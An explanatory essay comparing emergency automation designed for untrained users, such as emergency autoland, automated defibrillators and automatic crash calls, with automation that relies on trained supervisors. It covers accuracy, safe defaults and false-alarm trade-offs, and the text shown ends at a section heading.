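# Emergency automation for untrained users compared with automation for trained supervisors

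## Two kinds of automation and the person each one assumes

Emergency automation is equipment or software that carries out part of the response to an emergency, such as calling for help after a crash. Some of it works alongside a trained person. An airliner's autoland system flies the aircraft to the runway in poor visibility while the pilots watch the instruments, ready to take back the controls. Other systems have to work for whoever is there, trained or not. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger can press a button, and an emergency autoland system will select an airport, fly there and land. A bystander in a railway station can follow the spoken instructions of an automated external defibrillator, a portable device that reads a person's heart rhythm and determines whether the heart needs an electric shock.

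The passenger and the bystander are untrained users, who have had no instruction in the system and may first encounter it during the emergency. The airline pilots are trained supervisors, qualified to monitor the automation, judge its output and take over from it. Simplifying the screen of an expert's system is not enough to make it suitable for untrained users, because the expert was also doing work that never appeared on the screen.

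### The do-nothing test

The two kinds of automation differ in what happens when the person present does nothing or does the wrong thing. Automation for untrained users still brings everyone to safety, or at least leaves them no worse off than they would have been without it. Expert-assistive automation depends in part on a trained supervisor for its safety, so people can come to harm if that person doesn't notice, decide or act as the design requires.

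Emergency autoland can land an aircraft even if nobody aboard acts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways such a system can start, two of them automatic. The system checks whether the pilot responds after it has steadied an aircraft that was flying erratically, or after an automatic emergency descent, and starts the landing if there is no response. The third way is manual, and a passenger can do it. On the newly certified Epic E1000 AX, passengers can start the system from several places in the cabin, as Godlewski reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (2026).

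Airline autoland is also unsuitable for an untrained user. Setting it up takes dozens of steps and knowledge of the cockpit instruments, according to Hughes's *Landing a plane without training might just be possible. Here's how* (2026). Leaving it unmonitored after set-up is also dangerous. *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Notification and Pilot Awareness*, an FAA safety alert to operators, describes incidents in which interference with the localizer, the radio signal that marks the runway's centreline, caused aircraft to deviate from that line at the most critical phase of landing. Pilots who are paying attention can break off the approach, but an untrained passenger would probably not know that anything was wrong.

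The automated defibrillator handles wrong actions well, but it does nothing for the patient if the bystander leaves it in its cabinet. The same is true of any system that a person has to start, and the most one can ask of such a system is that inaction should not make matters worse. Unlike a manual defibrillator, the automated one will not shock someone who has only fainted, even if a bystander attaches it and presses the shock button. It analyses the heart rhythm first and arms itself only if it finds one that a shock could correct.

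The test is what a design needs from people, whether or not they provide it. The standards bodies ISO and SAE International take the same approach in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which defines a person's "role" as the one the design expects of them. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. A system designed for experts is therefore still an expert's system when they get bored and stop paying attention.

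### The three jobs of a trained supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what work is left for a human supervisor once a computer runs the process, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from flight decks. The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, calls someone more experienced or takes over. Before that intervention, someone has to judge whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable". Monitoring, judging and taking over draw on different kinds of knowledge, and a design for untrained users has to replace each of them separately.

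To monitor a process, a person has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In Bainbridge's example of a batch process, the readings have to follow a particular path over time, and someone who does not know the path cannot see a departure from it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise argues that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. (Skilled supervisors are also bad at watching for faults that almost never occur.) A system for untrained users therefore has to detect its own faults. It also has to turn each fault into an instruction the user can follow, because a fault code helps only someone who knows the codes.

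Even experts find it hard to judge whether an automated decision is right. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. If designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis a person should overrule it. An untrained user has even less knowledge to base that judgement on. Designers can limit the system to decisions they can specify completely and test in advance, or have it pass doubtful ones to a professional elsewhere. Asking the user "Do you want to proceed?" does neither, and leaves the decision to someone without the expertise to make it.

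Taking over from automation requires practised skill and current knowledge of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A passenger has had neither that preparation nor years of practice, so the automation needs to reach a safe end by itself. Bainbridge advised that plants shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She was writing about trained operators who had too little time to respond. Untrained users are in much the same position however slowly the failure unfolds, because a few more minutes would not give them the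 skill to take over.

The exception is the other option on Bainbridge's list, calling someone more experienced, who can help by radio. Hughes mentions documented cases of people landing small aircraft with guidance from air traffic controllers and flight instructors. In 2022 a BBC journalist with no flying experience landed a two-seater that way, in a staged exercise with a real pilot on board pretending to be dead. But the untrained person has to know whom to call and how, unless the system places the call itself.

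### Fallback, operating limits, safe end state and accuracy

Much of the useful vocabulary comes from driving, where engineers have had to specify exactly who is responsible at each moment. One such term is "fallback", the person or system that must act when the automation fails or reaches its limits. For example, if a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the driver to steer around it, the driver is the fallback.

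Operating limits are the conditions within which the system is designed to work. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to air traffic controllers, states that emergency autoland does not account for closed runways, construction or equipment on the runway when it selects an airport. A pilot would learn of a closed runway from the airport's notices or the controller. When a passenger is in the pilot's place, someone on the ground has to account for these hazards.

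A safe end state is one in which the system can stop acting without leaving the people involved in greater danger, such as a car parked on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. The driving standard calls this a "minimal risk condition". A proposal from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that if the term means only the best state a given system can manage in the circumstances, every system reaches it by definition, including one that can only stop dead in its lane. The proposal therefore separates an attainable condition, which allows for the automation's own limitations, from an expected condition, which allows only for those of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both, because no system could do better. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, stopping in the lane may again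 be all the automation can manage, but it has still failed, because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

Automation for untrained users should be designed for the expected condition. Someone has to decide what the people in danger need before asking what the product can deliver. Otherwise, any product will pass the do-nothing test.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a system recognises an emergency. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases in which it does not activate. If a defibrillator analyses 100 heart rhythms that need a shock and 100 that do not, and advises a shock for 95 of the first group and 2 of the second, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 98%. The 5 undetected cases are missed activations, in which the system fails to act in a real emergency, and the 2 unneeded shocks it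 advised are false activations, in which it acts without one. A trained supervisor will catch some errors of both kinds, but an untrained user will catch few, so the error rate of the user and system together is close to that of the detector alone.

### The same function for different users

Several emergency functions exist in both forms.

| Function | System | User | What the user must know | Fallback |
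|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a heart rhythm | Automated defibrillator | Bystander | How to switch it on and follow prompts | Emergency call handler, then paramedics |
| | Manual defibrillator | Clinician | How to read the rhythm, when to shock and at what energy | The clinician |
| Landing an aircraft | Emergency autoland | Passenger | Where the button is, or nothing | No one aboard; the system must complete the landing |
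| | Airline autoland | Airline pilots | How to set it up, recognise a bad approach and fly the aircraft | The pilots |
| Alerting someone to a road danger | Automatic crash call | Vehicle occupants, perhaps unconscious | Nothing | Emergency call handler |
| | Warning on a display | Professional driver | What the warning means and how to respond | The driver |
| Advising on symptoms | AI advice to a patient | Patient or caregiver | How to describe the problem | No one, unless the design brings in a professional |
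| | AI advice to a clinician | Clinician | Enough medicine to check the reasons for the advice | The clinician |

The crash call and the driver's warning are the loosest match, since the call follows a crash and the warning is meant to prevent one. Both systems detect a danger and alert someone who can act, but the call goes to a professional outside the vehicle and the warning goes to the driver. ISO and SAE leave warnings out of their scale of driving automation because a warning automates none of the driving and does not change the driver's role.

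Advice to a patient may have no fallback at all. An advice system cannot carry out its own recommendation, so the patient has to both judge the advice and act on it. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a medical device, while software that makes them to a health professional can fall outside the legal definition if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for them. The FDA withholds this exemption from software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because it considers a clinician unlikely to have time for that review. This is a problem for emergency systems designed for experts, since even a fully trained supervisor may not have time to judge the system's recommendations.

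### Why the amount of automation is a different question

A machine can do more of a task without reducing what its user needs to know, as driving automation shows. The ISO/SAE scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the UN rule on driver control assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, describes such systems as supporting the driver rather than replacing one. At Level 3 the car performs the entire driving task within its operating limits, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Under the standard, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Only cars at Level 4 and above must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. A Level 3 car that can pull over only when there is a clear shoulder remains at Level 3.

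Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the scale, sorts features by what the user will have to do. Some features require the user to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", and others "in order to reach your destination". The second kind is acceptable for an untrained user, because someone who fails to drive when prompted will only be late.

International rules now make a similar distinction. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of feature under the new UN framework, one that requires a fallback user to resume control on request and one that works without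 such a person. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the accompanying guidance, SAE argued that features of both classes must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operating limits. On that view, both classes have the same safe end state but differ in whether a person may have to help reach it.

A defibrillator automates very little, mainly the decision to shock, and leaves the bystander to fetch it, attach the pads and press on the patient's chest. An airliner's autoland does far more of the work but also requires far more of its user.

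A single product can also serve as both kinds of automation. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, the first certified system of its kind, and that it had landed an aircraft in a real emergency only once on record. That flight, in December 2025, carried two conscious pilots and no untrained user. According to the operator's explanation in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the system engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots chose to leave it running, given the ice, cloud and mountains around them and the unknown cause of the failure. They monitored it and stood ready to fly the aircraft themselves. A system designed for novices therefore had trained supervisors on that flight, although its automatic radio messages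 reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The landing is good evidence that the system can fly the approach, but much weaker evidence of how it would work for a frightened passenger alone in the cabin.

Some users have only a little training. A volunteer who has practised with a defibrillator for an hour is not strictly untrained, and will probably attach the pads faster than someone who has never practised. But the volunteer still cannot tell from a heart rhythm whether the device has read it correctly. If the device depended on that check, an hour's practice would not be enough for the volunteer to use it safely.

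## Choosing which decisions to leave to an untrained user: the automated defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED) leaves some decisions to the bystander, such as whether a person who has collapsed is unconscious. It automates one decision, whether the heart's electrical rhythm calls for a shock, because reading that rhythm takes training. The manufacturer makes others in advance, such as how strong the shock should be, so the bystander doesn't have to make them during the rescue. A clinician with a manual defibrillator makes nearly all of these decisions.

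### A rescue step by step

AEDs treat two conditions in which the heart has electrical activity but pumps no blood. In ventricular fibrillation the heart muscle quivers chaotically, and in pulseless ventricular tachycardia it beats too fast to move blood. A shock can end either one and let a normal heartbeat return. Philips' *OnSite Defibrillator Owner's Manual* (2023) describes a rescue with the HeartStart OnSite, a model for public places.

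The user first has to recognise that someone may need the device. Philips gives two signs, unconsciousness and the absence of normal breathing, which anyone can check by looking and listening. For the Powerheart, a family of AEDs intended for people trained to use them, the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) adds a third, the absence of a pulse. Feeling for a pulse takes practice, so a design for untrained users is better without a pulse check. Users will sometimes misjudge the first two signs as well, and the rhythm analysis can catch the mistake only if they have attached the AED.

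Pulling a green handle switches the OnSite on, starts the voice instructions and opens the cartridge that holds the pads. There is no mode to select. The user bares the patient's chest and sticks the two pads where the pictures show. The device checks the contact by measuring the electrical resistance between the pads, and starts analysing the heart rhythm without waiting for a command.

With a manual defibrillator, a clinician reads the rhythm from a trace on a screen. Betzer and Lyngby, in *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest*, gave the same 20 heart rhythms to 14 Danish ambulance staff and to an AED. The staff took 6.4 seconds per rhythm and classified 93% correctly, while the AED took 6.7 seconds and made no mistakes. In a manikin study, *Comparison of hands-off time during CPR with manual and semi-automatic defibrillation*, paramedics interrupted chest compressions for about 20%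 of the resuscitation in manual mode and 30% in automatic mode, but 12% of their manual shocks were inappropriate. A review, *A comparison of biphasic manual and semi-automatic external defibrillation* (2023), cites a study of 14,776 defibrillation episodes in which semi-automatic use was associated with 68% higher odds of a shock within two minutes than manual use.

The OnSite charges only if the analysis finds a shockable rhythm. A clinician would choose the energy, but the OnSite delivers a nominal 150 joules to every adult. It adjusts the pulse length to the electrical resistance of the patient's chest, which keeps the energy between 128 and 160 joules.

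The user then checks that no one is touching the patient and presses a flashing orange button. Until the button is pressed, the device continues to analyse the heart rhythm, and it disarms if the patient no longer needs a shock. It also disarms if nobody presses the button within 30 seconds, and the voice prompts move on to cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions with rescue breaths. If the user freezes at the button, the patient therefore misses a shock, but the rescue continues. A clinician with a manual defibrillator decides when to charge and when to shock, and can fit both around the compressions.

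After a shock, the prompts tell the user to give CPR, and pressing a blue button starts spoken instructions on hand position, depth and timing. About two minutes later, the device analyses the rhythm again. If an analysis finds nothing to shock, the prompts call for CPR only "if needed", and the user has the harder task of deciding whether it is. The device reads electrical signals, but a heart can have an orderly electrical rhythm without pumping blood. A clinician would check for a pulse, while Philips gives simpler signs that CPR is unnecessary, such as the patient moving or regaining consciousness.

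### How accurate the rhythm analysis has to be

Philips tested the OnSite's algorithm on libraries of recorded heart rhythms, judging it mainly against recordings on which three physicians all agreed. Innolitics' *HeartStart OnSite Defibrillator (Model M5066A) and HeartStart Home Defibrillator (Model M5068A)* (2019) includes the FDA's summary of the results for the OnSite and its home version, alongside the American Heart Association's goals. The algorithm detected 98.7% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the kind with large, clear waves, against a goal of over 90%. It detected 78% of cases of ventricular tachycardia, against a goal of over 75%. It correctly advised no shock for all 300 normal rhythms, against a goal of over 99%.

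The goal is strictest for normal rhythm because a mistaken shock can throw a working heart into fibrillation. A clinician would see a normal trace and hold back, but a bystander who has mistaken a faint for cardiac arrest will probably press the button when prompted. According to Innolitics, the home version has no manual-shock capability, so the bystander cannot use it to shock someone against the algorithm's advice.

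Failing to shock a patient who needs it is also serious. According to Philips, the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute of delay, and the AED may not analyze the heart rhythm again for two minutes. But the patient can receive CPR in the meantime, and is little worse off than if there had been no AED.

Ventricular tachycardia is harder to judge than fibrillation, because some people who have it still have circulation. In a separate set of 115 less clear-cut recordings of tachycardia, the three physicians disagreed on 71% of them. The algorithm advised a shock for only 13 of the 55 that most of the physicians would have shocked, and for 2 of the 60 that most would not. It also detected only 52 of 97 cases of weak or slow ventricular fibrillation. The device defaults to not shocking when a rhythm is doubtful, which Philips attributes to patient safety.

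Suppose that bystanders attach an AED to 1,000 people, 300 of whom have a shockable rhythm. The table below applies the rates above to this group, counting one analysis per person. Both the 300 and the breakdown by rhythm are illustrative.

| Rhythm | People | Errors at the measured rates | Errors if the algorithm only just met its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 280 | 4 missed shocks | 28 missed shocks |
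| Ventricular tachycardia | 20 | 4 missed shocks | 5 missed shocks |
| Normal rhythm | 20 | None | Fewer than 1 wrong shock |
| Other rhythms with no need for a shock | 280 | None | 14 wrong shocks |
| No electrical activity | 400 | None | 20 wrong shocks |
| Total | 1,000 | 8 missed, 0 wrong | 33 missed, 34 wrong |

The measured rates probably overstate the algorithm's accuracy. If 30 of the 280 cases of fibrillation were weak rather than coarse, missed shocks would rise from 8 to about 22. The algorithm made no errors on 850 non-shockable recordings, but that sample is too small to rule out rare errors. If its true accuracy were at the lower confidence limits in the FDA summary, it would give about 11 wrong shocks. Most would go to people with no electrical activity in the heart, who would lose time for compressions but have no heartbeat to disrupt.

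Results from real rescues are slightly worse. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 AED recordings containing 3,310 analyses. Specificity was 98%, which would mean 14 wrong shocks among the 700 non-shockable people in the example. They attributed 28 of the 44 wrong shock recommendations to the operator and 15 to the device. Only 2 of the 44 led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

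The user's check for consciousness and breathing also reduces the number of wrong shocks. In a trial described in the FDA summary for the Powerheart, the algorithm monitored 117 patients for a total of 1,139 hours. It detected all 92 shockable episodes and had a specificity of 99.4%, but 6 of its 98 detections were false because non-shockable episodes were more than ten times as common as shockable ones. A bystander who attaches an AED only to people who seem lifeless excludes most of the people with healthy hearts whom it could shock by mistake.

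### What the shock button is for

The OnSite is a semi-automatic AED, so someone must press a button to deliver the shock. Fully automatic models deliver it without any action by the user, as the FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* explains. In both types, the machine determines whether to shock. According to St John's *What's the difference between a semi or fully automatic*, the button gives people time to stand back.

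The button therefore leaves the user to check whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine cannot determine. This is a much better question than "Do you want to proceed?", because an untrained person can answer it by looking. But people under pressure often don't look. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, randomly assigned 176 untrained people to use a fully automatic or semi-automatic defibrillator in a simulated cardiac arrest, with a bystander touching the manikin's arm. In the 150 attempts they could analyse, both the rescuer and the bystander were clear of the manikin during the shock in 34% of cases with the fully automatic model, but in only 18% with the semi-automatic one.

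The researchers thought that the automatic model's extra instructions and semi-automatic users' lower attention to the bystander might explain the difference. Since the scenario always included someone touching the patient, the percentages do not show how often people are in danger in real rescues, but they are evidence against the idea that a button by itself makes the shock safer.

Having to press the shock button adds little time on average. Avive's *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, a page from an AED manufacturer, reports that the first shock came a mean of 22 seconds after the pads were attached with fully automatic models and 24 seconds with semi-automatic ones. But the delays ranged from 18 to 29 seconds with fully automatic models and from 11 to 99 with semi-automatic ones, so a few hesitant users can lose a lot of time even if the average barely changes. An older study of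 emergency medical technicians, *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, found a larger difference in the averages, 16.6 seconds for fully automatic models and 44.3 for semi-automatic ones, though the semi-automatic models were better at detecting fibrillation.

In the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues examined, 59 of 1,091 recommendations to shock led to no shock. The operator failed to deliver it in 33 cases and pressed the off button in 8, and someone had removed the AED in 17. They concluded that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of the errors they found.

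Their counts may also support keeping the button. By subtraction, no shock followed 18 of the 44 wrong recommendations (41%), compared with 41 of the 1,047 correct ones (4%). Some operators may have seen the patient move and held back, or they may already have been taking the pads off, which could itself have caused the wrong reading. If operators did hold back, a fully automatic model would have shocked some people who received no shock from a semi-automatic one. Even so, the evidence leans towards fully automatic models for untrained users, provided they give clear spoken warnings before the shock.

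### Defaults for doubtful cases

The OnSite's pads for young children reduce the shock energy from 150 joules to 50. Philips recommends them for patients who are under 25 kg or up to 8 years old, but a stranger may not know a child's age or weight. In that case, or if no child pads are available, Philips instructs the rescuer to use adult pads. It also recommends storing the device with adult pads installed, so someone who has never heard of child pads will use the adult ones by default.

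This default favours a shock, while the default for a doubtful rhythm is to withhold one, because the person may have a working heart. The device delivers the adult dose to a child only after it has detected a rhythm that is likely to be fatal without a shock, so too strong a shock is a smaller risk than none. Giving an adult the child's dose could also be fatal, since Philips warns that 50 joules may not work on an adult.

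Few untrained people manage to change the default even when they know they should. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) told 90 adults from schools and teacher-training colleges that experts recommend the child mode for children, then asked them to use an AED on a manikin slightly larger than a one-year-old. One model required a change of pads, and none of its 30 users managed it, although the child pads were in plain view. Another had a special key on the front but no prompt to use it, and 2 of 30 did. The third had a button marked for adults or children, and 18 of 30 switched it.

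Most participants had some CPR training and no real child was in danger, so results in an emergency would probably be worse. Yet almost all delivered a shock, because adult mode was already on. One of the exceptions refused to use the AED because the manikin looked like a child. Most untrained users will get the default setting, so it has to be acceptable for everyone. The instructions also need to make clear that using the default is better than stopping.

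The right default can also depend on whether there is an emergency. A series of triple chirps from the OnSite may mean that a self-test has found a serious fault. When there is no emergency, the owner should call Philips and not try to clear the fault by removing and reinserting the battery, because the device might then indicate that it is ready, and be put back on the wall, when it cannot deliver a shock. During a rescue, the advice is to try the device anyway, and reinserting the battery is worth a try, because a defibrillator that might work is better than none.

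### How a rescue goes wrong

An untrained user can stick a pad over clothing or leave it on its plastic liner. The OnSite detects poor contact and gives specific instructions, such as pressing the pads firmly or checking that the liner is off. If that fails, it prompts the user to replace the pads. The electrical resistance between the pads is a poor guide to their position on the body, so the user has to rely on pictures to place them.

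The pictures can mislead users if they show an adult when the patient is a small child. A small child should have one pad on the chest and the other on the back, but the AEDs that Hansen and colleagues tested showed the adult position, with both pads on the front. Only 13% of participants used the correct position, and the pads overlapped in 86% of the cases that the researchers could assess. Overlapping pads might prevent the AED from analyzing the heart rhythm or send less energy through the heart. A picture of a child, or a spoken instruction when someone selects child mode, would address this problem more directly than another general reminder about pad placement.

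Movement interferes with the rhythm analysis. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains that chest compressions create electrical disturbances that overlap with the heart's own signals. Jostling the patient or driving an ambulance does the same. When the OnSite detects interference, it delays its analysis and plays a prompt to stop all motion. If the interference lasts more than 30 seconds, the device pauses briefly so that people can deal with the cause, then tries again. A flashing light also warns people not to touch the patient.

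But stopping compressions also does harm. The longer the pause before a shock, the lower the chance that circulation will return, according to research reported in HealthDay's *Pauses in CPR Chest Compressions Detrimental*. *Effects of automated external defibrillators on hands-off intervals in lay rescuers* (Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues, 2022) notes that international guidelines allow no more than 10 seconds without compressions for defibrillation. The OnSite typically takes 8 seconds from the end of a CPR period to the shock, if the user presses the button promptly.

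A newer approach is to begin the analysis while compressions continue. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* describes an AED that does this and needs only a 5-second pause in compressions. In real resuscitations, its overall sensitivity was 94.9% and its specificity was at least 99.3%. During compressions, however, it correctly identified only 86.5% of hearts with no electrical activity as not needing a shock, which is below the required level, so the pause is still useful.

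After advising against a shock, the OnSite monitors the rhythm in the background and resumes the full analysis if a motionless patient develops a shockable rhythm. If it detects CPR, it turns the monitoring off so that the user can finish without interruption.

The quality of the compressions is harder to control. The OnSite gives instructions on depth and timing, while optional pads for one Powerheart model measure both and prompt the user to correct them. Both approaches depend on the user understanding the prompts. Philips warns that an AED may be of little use if it is set to a language the user doesn't know, and recommends choosing a language that most of the likely users understand. In an airport, some users will still have only the pictures and flashing lights to follow.

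## Deciding when the system starts itself: crash detection and false alarms

Someone has to fetch a defibrillator, but after a road crash the only people who know about the emergency may be unconscious. Some systems therefore call for help automatically. They use sensor readings to detect an emergency, and they will sometimes be wrong. The right balance between false activations and missed emergencies depends on the consequences of each.

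### From the crash to the call

The EU's eCall is an emergency-call system built into cars and vans. It starts automatically when the airbags deploy, and people in the vehicle can also start it with an SOS button (Highways News, *eCall praised for "untapped potential" amid concerns about false alarms*).

The vehicle then calls 112, the European emergency number, and sends a "minimum set of data". This includes the vehicle's location, make and identification number (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026, *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*). It also includes the direction of travel, which helps crews find the right side of a motorway. A voice line opens between the vehicle and the call centre, though some manufacturers route the call through their own service centres first. If nobody in the vehicle answers, Finnish dispatchers pass the case on to the rescue services, so people who can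 do nothing still get help.

The system can miss crashes. EU rules require eCall to work after frontal and side collisions but set no requirement for other kinds of crash (de Winkel, 2025, *Mogelijk gevolg van uitfasering 2G/3G-netwerken voor de effectiviteit van eCall*, a study for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV). For example, eCall might not work in a car that has gone into a canal.

New types of car and van have had to carry eCall since March 31, 2018. The original version depends on 2G and 3G phone networks, which operators are closing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024), new types have had to support eCall over 4G and 5G since January 1, 2026. From January 1, 2027, authorities must refuse to register any new vehicle without this support.

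3G4G's *Next Generation eCall Finally Moves to 4G and 5G* (2026) cites an estimate by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that 66.8 million passenger vehicles will still have the older eCall at the end of 2027. Call centres must accept calls from these vehicles for as long as a suitable network operates in their country. In Finland, the last 2G licences expire at the end of 2029.

In the UK, the problem affects new cars. The government's guidance, *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), warns that the 4G and 5G version of eCall may not work before March 31, 2027, and tells people to use a mobile phone or a roadside phone instead. The SOS button looks the same whether or not the call will go through. Few drivers will have read the guidance before they crash, and a passenger almost certainly won't have.

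An untrained user can't easily check eCall except by calling the emergency services, so the system has to test itself. IGARR's *EU: Adoption of a new delegated regulation for eCall* (2025) describes new EU provisions for testing each failure mode of the self-test separately and for testing any back-up power supply.

Phones and watches can detect crashes without a connection to the airbags. Apple's Crash Detection, introduced in 2022, looks for a combination of sudden deceleration, rotation, a change in cabin pressure as the airbags inflate, a change in speed and a loud noise. At launch, the device sounded an alarm and gave its owner about 20 seconds to cancel. If the owner didn't, it called the emergency services and played a recorded message with its location. Google's version for Pixel phones uses motion, location and sound, and gives the owner about a minute to cancel.

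Unlike a detector built into a car, a phone's detector also has to distinguish a crash from a roller coaster ride or a fall on a ski slope.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose that, given the sensor readings, the probability of a real emergency is p. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each such error has a cost, C_false. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, at a cost of C_missed. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_missed, which simplifies to:

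p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a crash is 99 times as bad as making a needless call, the threshold for calling is a crash probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The system should therefore call even when there probably was no crash, so a high share of false calls does not prove that the threshold is badly set.

The threshold should vary with location. A missed activation may be fatal on an empty road, but it does little harm on a busy motorway, where somebody else will usually phone within minutes. Highways News describes a crash in Cardiff in March 2023 that killed three people and seriously injured two, and nobody found the car for 46 hours. A detector that took account of the road and the time of day could call for help on weaker evidence where witnesses are unlikely.

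The probability that a call is real depends heavily on how rare crashes are. Suppose that people make 10 million car journeys, 100 of which end in a severe crash. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.99% would catch 95 of the crashes. It would also activate on 0.01% of the other journeys, or about 1,000 of them, so only about 9% of its calls would be real. The table shows the effect of improving the detector in different ways. All the numbers are illustrative.

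| Design | Real crashes reported | False calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Specificity raised to 99.999% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Original detector with a cancel window, used in 90% of false activations | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching every crash barely changes the share of calls that are real, because almost all journeys are uneventful. A cancel window can help as much as a detector with a tenth of the false activations. It tests whether anyone is in a condition to respond, which crash sensors cannot measure. But it also delays every real call, and the last row's result holds only if nobody who needs help cancels by mistake, as someone who is dazed and insists they are fine might do.

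### False calls in practice

Mesimäki and colleagues examined 19,886 road incidents for which Finnish call centres received at least one eCall between April 2021 and September 2025. They classed 80.6% of them as invalid, meaning the call needed no action or was groundless. The figure was 55.3% for automatic calls and 94.0% for calls made with the button.

By the threshold rule, the automatic calls were worthwhile as a group if missing an emergency is at least 1.2 times as bad as making a false call. For the button calls, missing an emergency would have to be about 16 times as bad. These ratios are averages, so the weakest triggers in each group will be harder to justify.

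The same pattern appears in other countries. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that people made more than 85% of the UK's eCalls in 2024 with the button. About three quarters of those were false, compared with about a third of automatic calls. De Winkel reports that the Netherlands had 30,412 eCalls in 2024 and that ambulances were sent for only about 2% of them. That 2% is not the share of calls that were genuine, since a driver stranded in a live lane may need the police but not an ambulance.

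People seem worse than sensors at recognising a crash partly because many of those who press the button are not trying to report one. Finnish dispatchers mentioned tourists, new owners testing the button and children playing with it. Most of the invalid button calls were short, with a median of about 18 seconds, which suggests that people pressed the button by accident and soon realised. An analysis in Ireland, described by Highways News, found clusters of false calls around car-hire sites and dealerships.

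Business Motoring's *Three-quarters of SOS button presses considered false alarms* reports recommendations to label the buttons clearly and educate drivers. Labels seem more useful for untrained users, because education is unlikely to reach a tourist in a hire car. A spoken warning before the call connects would also alert anyone who pressed the button out of curiosity to what they had done. Making the button much harder to press would be a mistake, because someone with a broken wrist may need it.

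The automatic false calls have different causes. Business Motoring notes that hard speed bumps and failing batteries can trigger them, and the Finnish dispatchers had received calls from parked cars disturbed by snowploughs and from new cars on their way to dealers. Mesimäki and colleagues identified 88 vehicle models that had a high rate of eCalls and for which more than 80% of the calls were invalid. Manufacturers could start by fixing those models instead of making every car's detector less sensitive.

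A person can also screen the calls before they reach an emergency centre. Only 1.9% of the eCalls that reached Finnish emergency centres through manufacturers' service centres were invalid, compared with 87.6% of those that came directly. However, dispatchers said that going through a service centre sometimes caused significant delays, and that other people had often reported the crash by the time the call arrived.

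Phones have made false emergency calls in clusters. In the autumn of 2022, the dispatch centre for the area around Kings Island, an amusement park in Ohio, received several calls from iPhones on the rides. In one weekend in January 2023, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash calls from the county's four ski areas, none of them for a real emergency. A fire department in the ski region of Nagano, Japan, received 919 emergency calls between mid-December 2022 and late January 2023. Of these, 134 were false calls, mostly from iPhones.

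Apple adjusted the detector in software updates in November 2022 and February 2023, but described the changes in its release notes only as "optimizations". Without comparable counts from before and after, it is hard to know how much the changes helped. A fall in false calls alone would not show that the detector had improved, because a less sensitive detector also makes fewer calls for real crashes.

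False calls can put people in danger. Finnish rescue workers told Mesimäki and colleagues that they send a unit whenever they cannot rule out an emergency. The unit is then unavailable for other incidents and may have to drive fast over a long distance, among drivers who react unpredictably to sirens. One crew searched a busy city street for a car that turned out to be driving normally.

### Whether automatic calls save time or lives

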